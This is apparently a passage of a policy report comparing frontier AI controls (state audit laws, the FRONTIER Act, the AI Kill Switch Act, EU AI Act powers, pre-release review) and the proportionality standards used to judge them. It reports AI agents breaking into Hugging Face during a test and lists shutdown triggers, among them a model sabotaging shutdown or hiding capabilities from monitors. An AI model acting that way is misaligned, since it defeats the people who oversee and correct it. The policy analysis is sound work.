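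The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office. The seven days would begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), so a company couldn't delay reporting until it was certain.

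### Outside audits

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of AI laboratories' safety practices, beginning in 2028. The auditor checks whether a company complies with the rules but doesn't approve models. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the audits apply to large frontier developers, and that the definitions, other duties and enforcement are nearly identical in the three states with frontier AI safety laws.

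The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had opposed the same audit requirement in New York in 2025. It argued that audits would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer, and that even the EU's code of practice lets developers assess themselves. The best reply is that a company's assessment of itself is weak evidence when the company would lose money by finding a problem. The largest laboratories have also since agreed to outside auditors, which makes it harder to argue that audits are useless.

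In September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press says it relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, while leaving room for later regulation. No incident or capability triggers the accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, points out that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. The accord's advantage is speed, because if the companies keep their promise to hire auditors by the end of 2026, those auditors will start a year or more before the ones Illinois requires.

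California recently passed two laws to help decide who is fit to audit AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. To show why independence matters, Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and many bad securities got top grades. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which has a long tradition of testing how products fail.

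Some AI executives prefer an industry-run body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A broker it punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. Congress hasn't created an AI version, and its triggers, standard of evidence and appeals process are undecided. Companies that didn't join would presumably be exempt unless a law required membership. Lorica doesn't think laboratories should write their own rules, though he concedes the strongest argument for the idea, that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems.

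### The FRONTIER Act and the fate of state laws

Federal law could replace much of what the three states have done. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Under it, private verifiers licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would audit frontier developers, and each violation could cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

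Obernolte and Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill also contains an emergency power to shut models down.

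Much of the dispute over the bill concerns Section 9(b). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the state laws do. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version, which would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the text by the end of the month.

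CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The $600 billion covers state AI laws of every kind. The three frontier laws probably account for very little of it, because they apply to a handful of companies and barely differ from one another. KPMG (2026) suggests that laws this similar could become a national standard in practice.

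The president has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Dunne credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The privacy group EPIC argues that only Congress can override a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

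Anthropic's draft bill resembles the FRONTIER Act but would override state laws more strongly and give officials weaker enforcement powers. Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. He quotes a more sympathetic reader, Charlie Bullock, who notes that the draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, the two powers that a president hostile to one company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had good reason to fear such abuse after June, but those powers would also have constrained it the most.

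### Review before release

An early draft of Executive Order 14409 would have made government review of new models compulsory, and a later draft would have given officials 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned the later draft in May, and the voluntary version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

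The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government, so they don't cover the whole delay before public release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, read the order as expecting this limited release to come before a general one. If a full 30-day review were followed by a partner stage as short as the 13 days OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days.

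A model qualifies for review if the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Models that are dangerous in other ways, for example in biology, are outside the review. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Neither law firm mentions any way to appeal the director's decision, but a developer that disagrees can decline to take part.

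The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to this section, so agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, such as the export law Commerce soon used against Anthropic.

Ropes & Gray expects the review to become the norm anyway, since companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Levi and colleagues note that the order sets no penalty for refusing, but that companies that refuse may be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as partners. A defender can answer that a fixed window at least lets developers plan, though this would be more convincing if developers could read the terms.

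After the agencies' 1 August deadline, an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the agencies published nothing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in October.

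Meanwhile, CAISI continued testing under separate agreements, which are also voluntary. By May, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. No statute establishes the centre, so a future administration could close it.

### The European Commission's powers

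The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. If its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Act exempts models used only for research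 before they reach the market, as well as military and national security uses. Publishing a model's weights lifts some duties for smaller models but not for those with systemic risk.

Unlike the American bills on emergency shutdown, the Act lets officials withdraw a model before it has caused an incident. Critics can object that Europeans would lose a product they cannot replace, and that developers who fear a withdrawal may launch late in Europe or not at all. The Commission can reply that it has several milder measures to try first, and that it can remove a model only from the European market, whereas Anthropic's shutdown in June affected everyone. Levi and colleagues call the American approach comparatively light-touch, which is true of the executive order but not of the export controls that followed it.

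### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering or shut it down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would operate the switch, and the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

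In the text Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A developer that only publishes weights for download couldn't obey a shutdown order, and would probably fall outside the bill.

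The revenue threshold could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so if a model must earn the $500 million by itself, the bill wouldn't have covered Fable 5 in 2026. If revenue from all of a company's large models counts together, new models wouldn't be excluded for lacking revenue of their own. The department could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update these definitions every year.

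The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

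Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't have to hold a hearing or meet a stated standard of proof. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. The bill gives the right to petition only to the company under the order, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal basis to sue.

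Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only a fifth of the daily revenue of one with $36.5 billion. The larger company might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to switch off its main product. The bill also lets the department ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could order such a company to comply.

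The bill would probably not have supported the June order, because Amazon found the jailbreak through testing and nobody reported deaths or large losses. But the bill would not change export law, so Commerce could still send another letter like Lutnick's.

The bill may also miss the kind of incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, but the bill's current wording doesn't clearly say so.

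The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the switch a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The article also questions whether foreign governments would want American agents with a remote off switch. The comparison with a backdoor is weak for hosted models, because their developers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The concern about foreign customers is more serious, because a law letting Homeland Security order shutdowns would make the risk those customers saw in June permanent.

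Adam Thierer of R Street raises a different concern in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies would do only what the rule requires, "as opposed to competing on safety". This could happen with any safety standard, and it is a better argument for raising the standard over time than for having none. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Moran defends the bill as a way to make sure people can still control the technology they build.

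California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a Californian order could take their models offline worldwide. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law after Newsom leaves office in January.

### Licences

A shutdown law lets officials withdraw a model that is already available, whereas a licensing law requires their approval before it becomes available. Licensing therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who also has to wait if officials are slow to decide.

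The United States does not require a general licence for frontier models. The MONITOR Act would come closest by requiring approval before the release of any advanced model. An earlier congressional bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The main objection to licensing is that an agency would rather be blamed for delaying a useful model than for approving a dangerous one, so it will tend to be slow. A licensing law can reduce this problem by setting a deadline after which silence counts as approval, the opposite of the Kill Switch Act's rule for appeals. But an understaffed agency might then approve a dangerous model by default. A training threshold could exempt ordinary developers, but thresholds become outdated quickly.

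### A pause, a ban or a treaty

The most restrictive proposals are Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Irreplaceable's halt to all frontier development, which the group says would give Congress time to write good laws. Newsom's recommendations include a narrower measure, a power to cap recursive self-improvement, defined there as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

Lorica doubts that anyone can enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement without defining it much more precisely. He asks whether the limit would cover a coding agent that improves training software, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Under the Californian definition, for example, if a single engineer approves each step, the successor arguably had human input, and the cap wouldn't apply even if AI had done nearly all the work.

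Another proposal would require companies to release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems. He prefers evaluating a model before it helps build the next one, but is unsure who should judge the result.

Supporters can reply that laws often begin with imprecise terms that regulators and courts refine. This gradual approach works less well when the penalty for misreading a term is the end of a research programme, so a pause would need a clear trigger, an authority that can inspect laboratories, and a condition for lifting the pause. A treaty would also need inspectors whom rival governments trust.

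### What can pass in 2027

On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act's co-author was rewriting it. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, it will lapse along with every other pending bill, and its sponsors will have to start again. He will be better placed to do so in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus.

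Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, and the president would have to negotiate it first.

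Trump might still sign a bill that set a single national standard, which the White House requested from Congress in March and CCIA's members also want. Democrats could accept such a standard in return for audits and emergency powers. But Trahan's rewrite lets stricter state laws survive, which removes much of the bill's appeal to the president. If the two sides can't agree, the laws of California, New York and Illinois will remain the strictest American rules written specifically for frontier developers.

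### The controls compared

| Control and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Which dangers | Where | How long | What evidence, and who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Catastrophic risks | State law, though anyone can read the reports | No end date | The developer's own tests; the state can seek penalties |
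| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | State law | Every year | An independent auditor |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies | AI safety in general | No stated limit | As long as each company chooses | Auditors the companies hire |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 (voluntary, terms secret) | Developers that take part | Advanced cyber capabilities | Any developer may take part | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Classified tests; the NSA decides |
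| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks | The EU market | While the model is on sale | Documents and Commission tests; EU courts |
| Industry-run regulator (an idea) | Member companies | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The body's own inspectors |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, under revision) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, by size | Catastrophic risks | United States | No stated end date | Independent auditors |
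| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, in committee) | Companies above the $100 million and $500 million thresholds | Loss of control and serious unintended harm | An order can affect users everywhere | No limit on an order | An incident, as determined by Homeland Security; D.C. Circuit |
| Licensing under the MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | Any danger that leads officials to refuse | United States | Until officials approve | The developer must satisfy officials |
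| Ban on superintelligence (bill) | Every developer | Loss of human control | United States, unless a treaty extends it | Permanent | Needs an agreed definition and inspections |

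## How each side judges whether a control is proportionate

People can agree on every fact about Fable 5 and still disagree about whether the June order was proportionate, because they use different standards to decide how much burden a danger justifies. Four standards come up most often. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. American agencies compare a rule's costs with its benefits. Some legal scholars recommend extra precaution against catastrophic or irreversible harms, while many free-market writers presume that people may innovate until somebody makes a strong case against it.

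### The European test

Galetta (2021) traces the European proportionality test to a 1958 judgment about pharmacies by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, so lawmakers have to choose the least onerous of the measures that would work. Finally, it must be balanced, meaning its disadvantages can't be out of proportion to the aim.

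A suitable and necessary measure can still fail if its burden is out of balance with its benefit, but judges don't often have to weigh the two precisely. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a measure is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* quotes a more lenient wording, under which a measure fails if its disadvantages are "wholly disproportionate" to its advantages. A control whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit could therefore pass.

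The Court is also stricter in some fields than in others. *The Principle of Proportionality and the Billerud Ruling* (Čičak, 2017) distinguishes policy choices, penalties and fundamental rights. A court will probably defer to officials if it sees the withdrawal of an AI model as a policy choice, but not if it sees it as a restriction on speech.

The European test doesn't bind the US Commerce Department, but American law contains parts of it. The supply-chain statute that Hegseth used against Anthropic similarly requires an action to be necessary, though the D.C. Circuit deferred to his finding that he had met this requirement. Such a requirement protects a company only if judges examine the alternatives closely.

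### Costs, benefits and the break-even probability

US federal agencies' duty to weigh costs and benefits comes mainly from Executive Order 12866 rather than the general rulemaking statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. Under the order, as quoted in the White House's *Circular A-4* (2023), agencies should adopt a regulation only after a "reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. Presidents can change the guidance on how to do this. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the White House budget office rescinded the 2023 edition in February 2025 and restored the 2003 edition. Commerce issued the June order as a letter, not a regulation, and published no comparison of its costs and benefits.

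Nieman Watchdog, a Harvard journalism site, describes how to make such a comparison for security spending. The benefit is the probability of a successful attack, multiplied by the losses it would cause and by the reduction in risk. Applied to AI, this means that a government should act if

p × H × e > C

where p is the probability of the harm without the control, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of it that the control prevents, and C is the control's cost, including losses to lawful users. The expected harm without the control is p × H. The control prevents a share e of that, so it averts p × H × e. Dividing both sides by H × e gives the break-even probability, above which the control is worth its cost:

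break-even probability = C / (H × e)

In an invented example, a model could cause a $100 billion disaster, and a control costing $400 million would prevent 40% of the expected harm. The control breaks even if the probability of the disaster is 1% ($400 million divided by $40 billion). If criminals can switch to other models, the control might prevent only 20% of the harm, and the break-even probability doubles to 2%. An official who puts the probability at 1.5% should therefore impose the control only if criminals can't switch.

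The same reasoning applies to a country that regulates alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK might deny people there the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. In the formula, C would be high and e low. The paper still favours some regulation of frontier developers, because doing nothing would leave Britain with few tools to protect its citizens.

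### What the formula leaves out

The break-even probability helps because officials don't have to estimate p exactly. They only need to decide whether it is above or below 1%, for example. But if some experts put the danger at 0.01% and others at 10%, they disagree even about that. Leaving the danger out of the calculation because nobody can measure it would be worse, since that amounts to setting p at zero.

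H can be just as uncertain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that AI systems connected to one another and to the rest of society can produce feedback loops and cascading failures, so the total damage could be far larger than the damage where the failure began. The paper therefore argues that cost-benefit analysis, which critics usually cite against precaution, can sometimes support it.

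The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. Some of the losses from the June order fell on people such as Legion's Canadian programmers, while much of any benefit went to Americans with networks to protect. An American official who ignores losses abroad will calculate a lower C than a French official would, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. The formula counts a $500 million loss the same whether 100 million users lose $5 each or 50 small companies go bankrupt, though these are different harms.

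Officials can also underestimate C by overlooking what else the same money and effort could have achieved. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, make this point about terrorism and call avoiding overreaction by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. They argue from a long record of attacks that the risk is limited. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so their conclusion is harder to apply there than their method.

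### Precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm

The strongest version of the precautionary principle is "better safe than sorry". Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar, criticises it because precautions can themselves be dangerous. For example, releasing Mythos 5 might help attackers, but withholding it might leave flaws in hospital software that defenders would otherwise have found, so the principle, taken literally, rules out both choices.

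The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a milder version, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, explains that "cost-effective" means officials must choose the cheapest way to achieve their aim, but don't have to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

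Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes separate principles for two kinds of danger. If a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, compares this to buying land with gold deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine, in order to be able to mine them if extraction becomes cheaper.

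The break-even formula leaves out this value because it treats a control as a single decision. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a permanent ban would cost $2 billion. Releasing the model has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the ban isn't worthwhile. But officials could instead spend $100 million to delay the release for a month of testing. If safe models always pass and officials ban any model that fails, the expected cost of this option depends on how likely the tests are to catch a dangerous model.

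| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | $2 billion |
| Release without testing | $1 billion |
| Delay, with tests that catch every dangerous model | $120 million |
| Delay, with tests that catch half of them | $610 million |
| Delay, with tests that catch none | $1.1 billion |

The delay is valuable only if officials learn something from it. Engineers learned a good deal in June by trying Amazon's jailbreak on other models, but they could probably have run those tests while customers still had access to Fable 5. The shutdown itself prevented misuse while they worked.

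Delay can cause permanent losses too. Sunstein notes that if a company starts drilling for oil five years late, nobody gets back the oil they would have had in those years. Similarly, a flaw that Mythos 5 would have found in June might have let an attacker in by July.

Sunstein describes another meaning of irreversibility, which applies to losses that differ in kind from money, such as the extinction of a species. He claims that money fails to capture what people lose in these cases, but not that the losses are infinitely bad. Many people would say that money also fails to capture the loss in human extinction, and they could reject the formula without disputing any of its numbers.

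### The presumption in favour of innovation

The formula also leaves open who has to supply the numbers. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Under its default of "innovation allowed", people may try new technologies without asking officials, and society deals with problems if they arise. Officials may restrict an invention only if they can make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

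Thierer mainly argues that nobody can see most of the losses a restriction causes. He gives the example of the internet, where commercial use was forbidden until 1989. The people who set that rule probably couldn't imagine online shops or search engines, so they would have left most of the losses out of any calculation. This is a strong reason to distrust low estimates of what a restriction would prevent. But people are also bad at imagining the harms of a new technology, so estimates of those harms may be too low as well.

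The presumption has an exception for extreme, direct threats to physical well-being. Thierer accepts that laws have sometimes restricted a technology in advance in such cases, though he calls them extremely rare. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* says that the approach leaves room for testing, certification and some regulation. An AI model that helped someone make a pandemic virus would clearly fall under the exception. The cyberattacks that the June order concerned are harder to classify, because shutting down a hospital might threaten lives but stealing customer records does not.

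Thierer also asks for clear evidence of actual harm before officials restrict anything, which is hard to reconcile with an exception for potential harm. Regulators can collect such evidence when a product causes many small injuries, but evidence from a single catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

### The June order, an annual audit and a 30-day review

The table below applies the break-even formula to three kinds of control, using invented figures. Here, p is the chance that the models covered by the control will cause a $100 billion disaster in the coming year.

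| Control | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day shutdown | $500 million | 5% | 10% |
| 18-day shutdown, when attackers have substitutes | $500 million | 2.5% | 20% |
| Annual audit of the leading developers | $30 million | 2% | 1.5% |
| 30-day review | $300 million | 20% | 1.5% |
| 30-day review that adds only nine days' delay | $90 million | 20% | 0.45% |

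The shutdown comes out worst because it lasted 18 days, about 5% of a year. Even if it prevented all misuse in that time, it would avert only about 5% of a danger spread evenly over the year. Defenders of the June order can reply that the danger was concentrated in the days after Amazon found the jailbreak. If the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments raised the share of harm prevented to 25%, the break-even probability would drop to 2%.

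Under the European test, the June order was suitable if its aim was to keep foreign intelligence services from using these two models. It was probably not necessary for all 18 days, because the list of 26 June was less onerous, though officials may not have had a workable alternative on the first night. A supporter of precaution could accept a brief stop for that reason, but would still want the least restrictive one that worked. Under Thierer's presumption, Commerce needed a compelling case and published none, though it may have had one based on secret intelligence that outsiders can't check.

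An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require from 2028, isn't worthwhile just because it costs far less than a shutdown. In the table, the audit has the same break-even probability as a review costing ten times as much, because it prevents much less harm. But substitutes reduce the value of an audit much less than they reduce the value of a ban on foreign users, because an audit can also prevent accidents inside a laboratory.

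Self-assessment would be less onerous than an audit, but under the European test that counts against the audit only if self-assessment protects the public equally well. Supporters of precaution would welcome audits but consider them too weak on their own, since the auditor can't stop a release. Under the presumption for innovation, an audit is easier to accept than a licence because developers can launch without permission. Thierer would still ask for evidence that voluntary self-regulation had failed, because he thinks it almost always works better than top-down rules.

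A 30-day review before release fits the precautionary standard best. Officials get time to learn about the model before it spreads, and no customer loses a service. The review matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights. It is much easier to justify if government testers work alongside the developer's own, as the last row of the table shows. A European judge looking for the least onerous measure would also favour that design. But the law is still unsettled on how much testing regulators can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* calls for scientific methods to help them decide.

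Under Executive Order 14409, testers can't block a release, so how much harm a review prevents depends on whether developers fix what the testers find. A compulsory review that could block releases would probably prevent more, but it is the kind of control that Thierer's presumption most clearly rules out unless officials can prove serious harm. The presumption allows a voluntary review as long as companies can refuse without punishment. The R Street Institute doubts that companies could refuse freely after June, and argues that Commerce's order amounted to the compulsory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

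| Standard | June order | Annual audit | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| European test | Too broad once Commerce could approve a list | Probably passes | Passes if the added delay is short |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Passes only if the danger was high or the talks achieved a lot | Passes if audits prevent enough harm | Passes at a fairly low probability if the added delay is short |
| Precaution | Supports a brief stop | Supports it, but wants more | Supports it strongly |
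| Presumption for innovation | Fails on the public evidence | Tolerable if it delays nothing | Acceptable if truly voluntary |

Under all four standards, a control that prevents no harm is disproportionate, however dangerous the model is, and a narrow control is preferable to a broad one that protects people no better. Commerce should therefore have readmitted vetted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff as soon as it safely could, though people can still disagree about when that was.

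Other conclusions depend on which standard is applied. Officials had a suspicion but little proof on the evening of 12 June, so a supporter of precaution could approve of the stop, while a supporter of permissionless innovation could not. They would also disagree about compulsory review of a model that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

### Which standards the three positions use

Defenders of controls mostly rely on precaution. Loveless describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the "conservative move", which makes sense if leaving a dangerous model running is the worse mistake. Some defenders use cost-benefit analysis and reach the same conclusion because they estimate H in the trillions of dollars.

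Critics of broad control use different standards. R Street and Cato come closest to Thierer's presumption. The security leaders' request for minimal restrictions is close to the European requirement of necessity. Moussouris argued that the order damaged American cyber defence, which would raise C. That argument could also persuade a supporter of precaution, because weaker defences are a danger too.

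Advocates of statutory control are closest to the European test, since they want officials to justify a measure to someone independent. But a statute can contain any of the four standards, so people who agree that Congress should decide may still want opposite laws. Londoño's proposal would write the presumption for innovation into law by requiring officials to persuade a judge before shutting down a model. The MONITOR Act would do the reverse by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

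### Facts, values and changes of standard

One way to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values is to ask whether two people would still disagree if they accepted the same p, H, e and C. Whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get from GPT-5.5 is a factual question, mainly about e. How many customers a shutdown drives away is a factual question about C. Better tests could narrow the first disagreement, and better sales figures could narrow the second.

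No test can settle how much a government should give up to avoid a worst case, how it should weigh losses abroad, or which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because these are questions of value. Estimates of the probability of disaster often mix questions of value with questions of fact, because people who expect disaster and people who don't are both extrapolating from very little evidence.

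People who apply the same standard can also reach opposite conclusions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who uses cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should postpone regulating AI's existential risks until they know more, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* uses the same kind of analysis to argue for acting early. Supporters of precaution also disagree, since those who fear a Chinese lead and those who fear losing control of AI could both describe their advice as precautionary.

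Some people change their standard from one case to the next. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by R Street, the administration said AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The executive order of 2 June followed the same presumption, but ten days later Commerce took a precautionary approach to Anthropic. Others keep their standard but change their estimate of the danger, as Ottenheimer accused some of the security leaders of doing.

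Officials can fairly apply different standards to different dangers if they say in advance which ones call for precaution and then apply the rule to every company. Sunstein, for example, recommends special precautions only for irreversible or catastrophic harms, so he would treat a dangerous virus and a faulty chatbot differently. Commerce's decision to leave GPT-5.5 alone would have been easier to defend if the government, before acting, had published the level of capability that worried officials.
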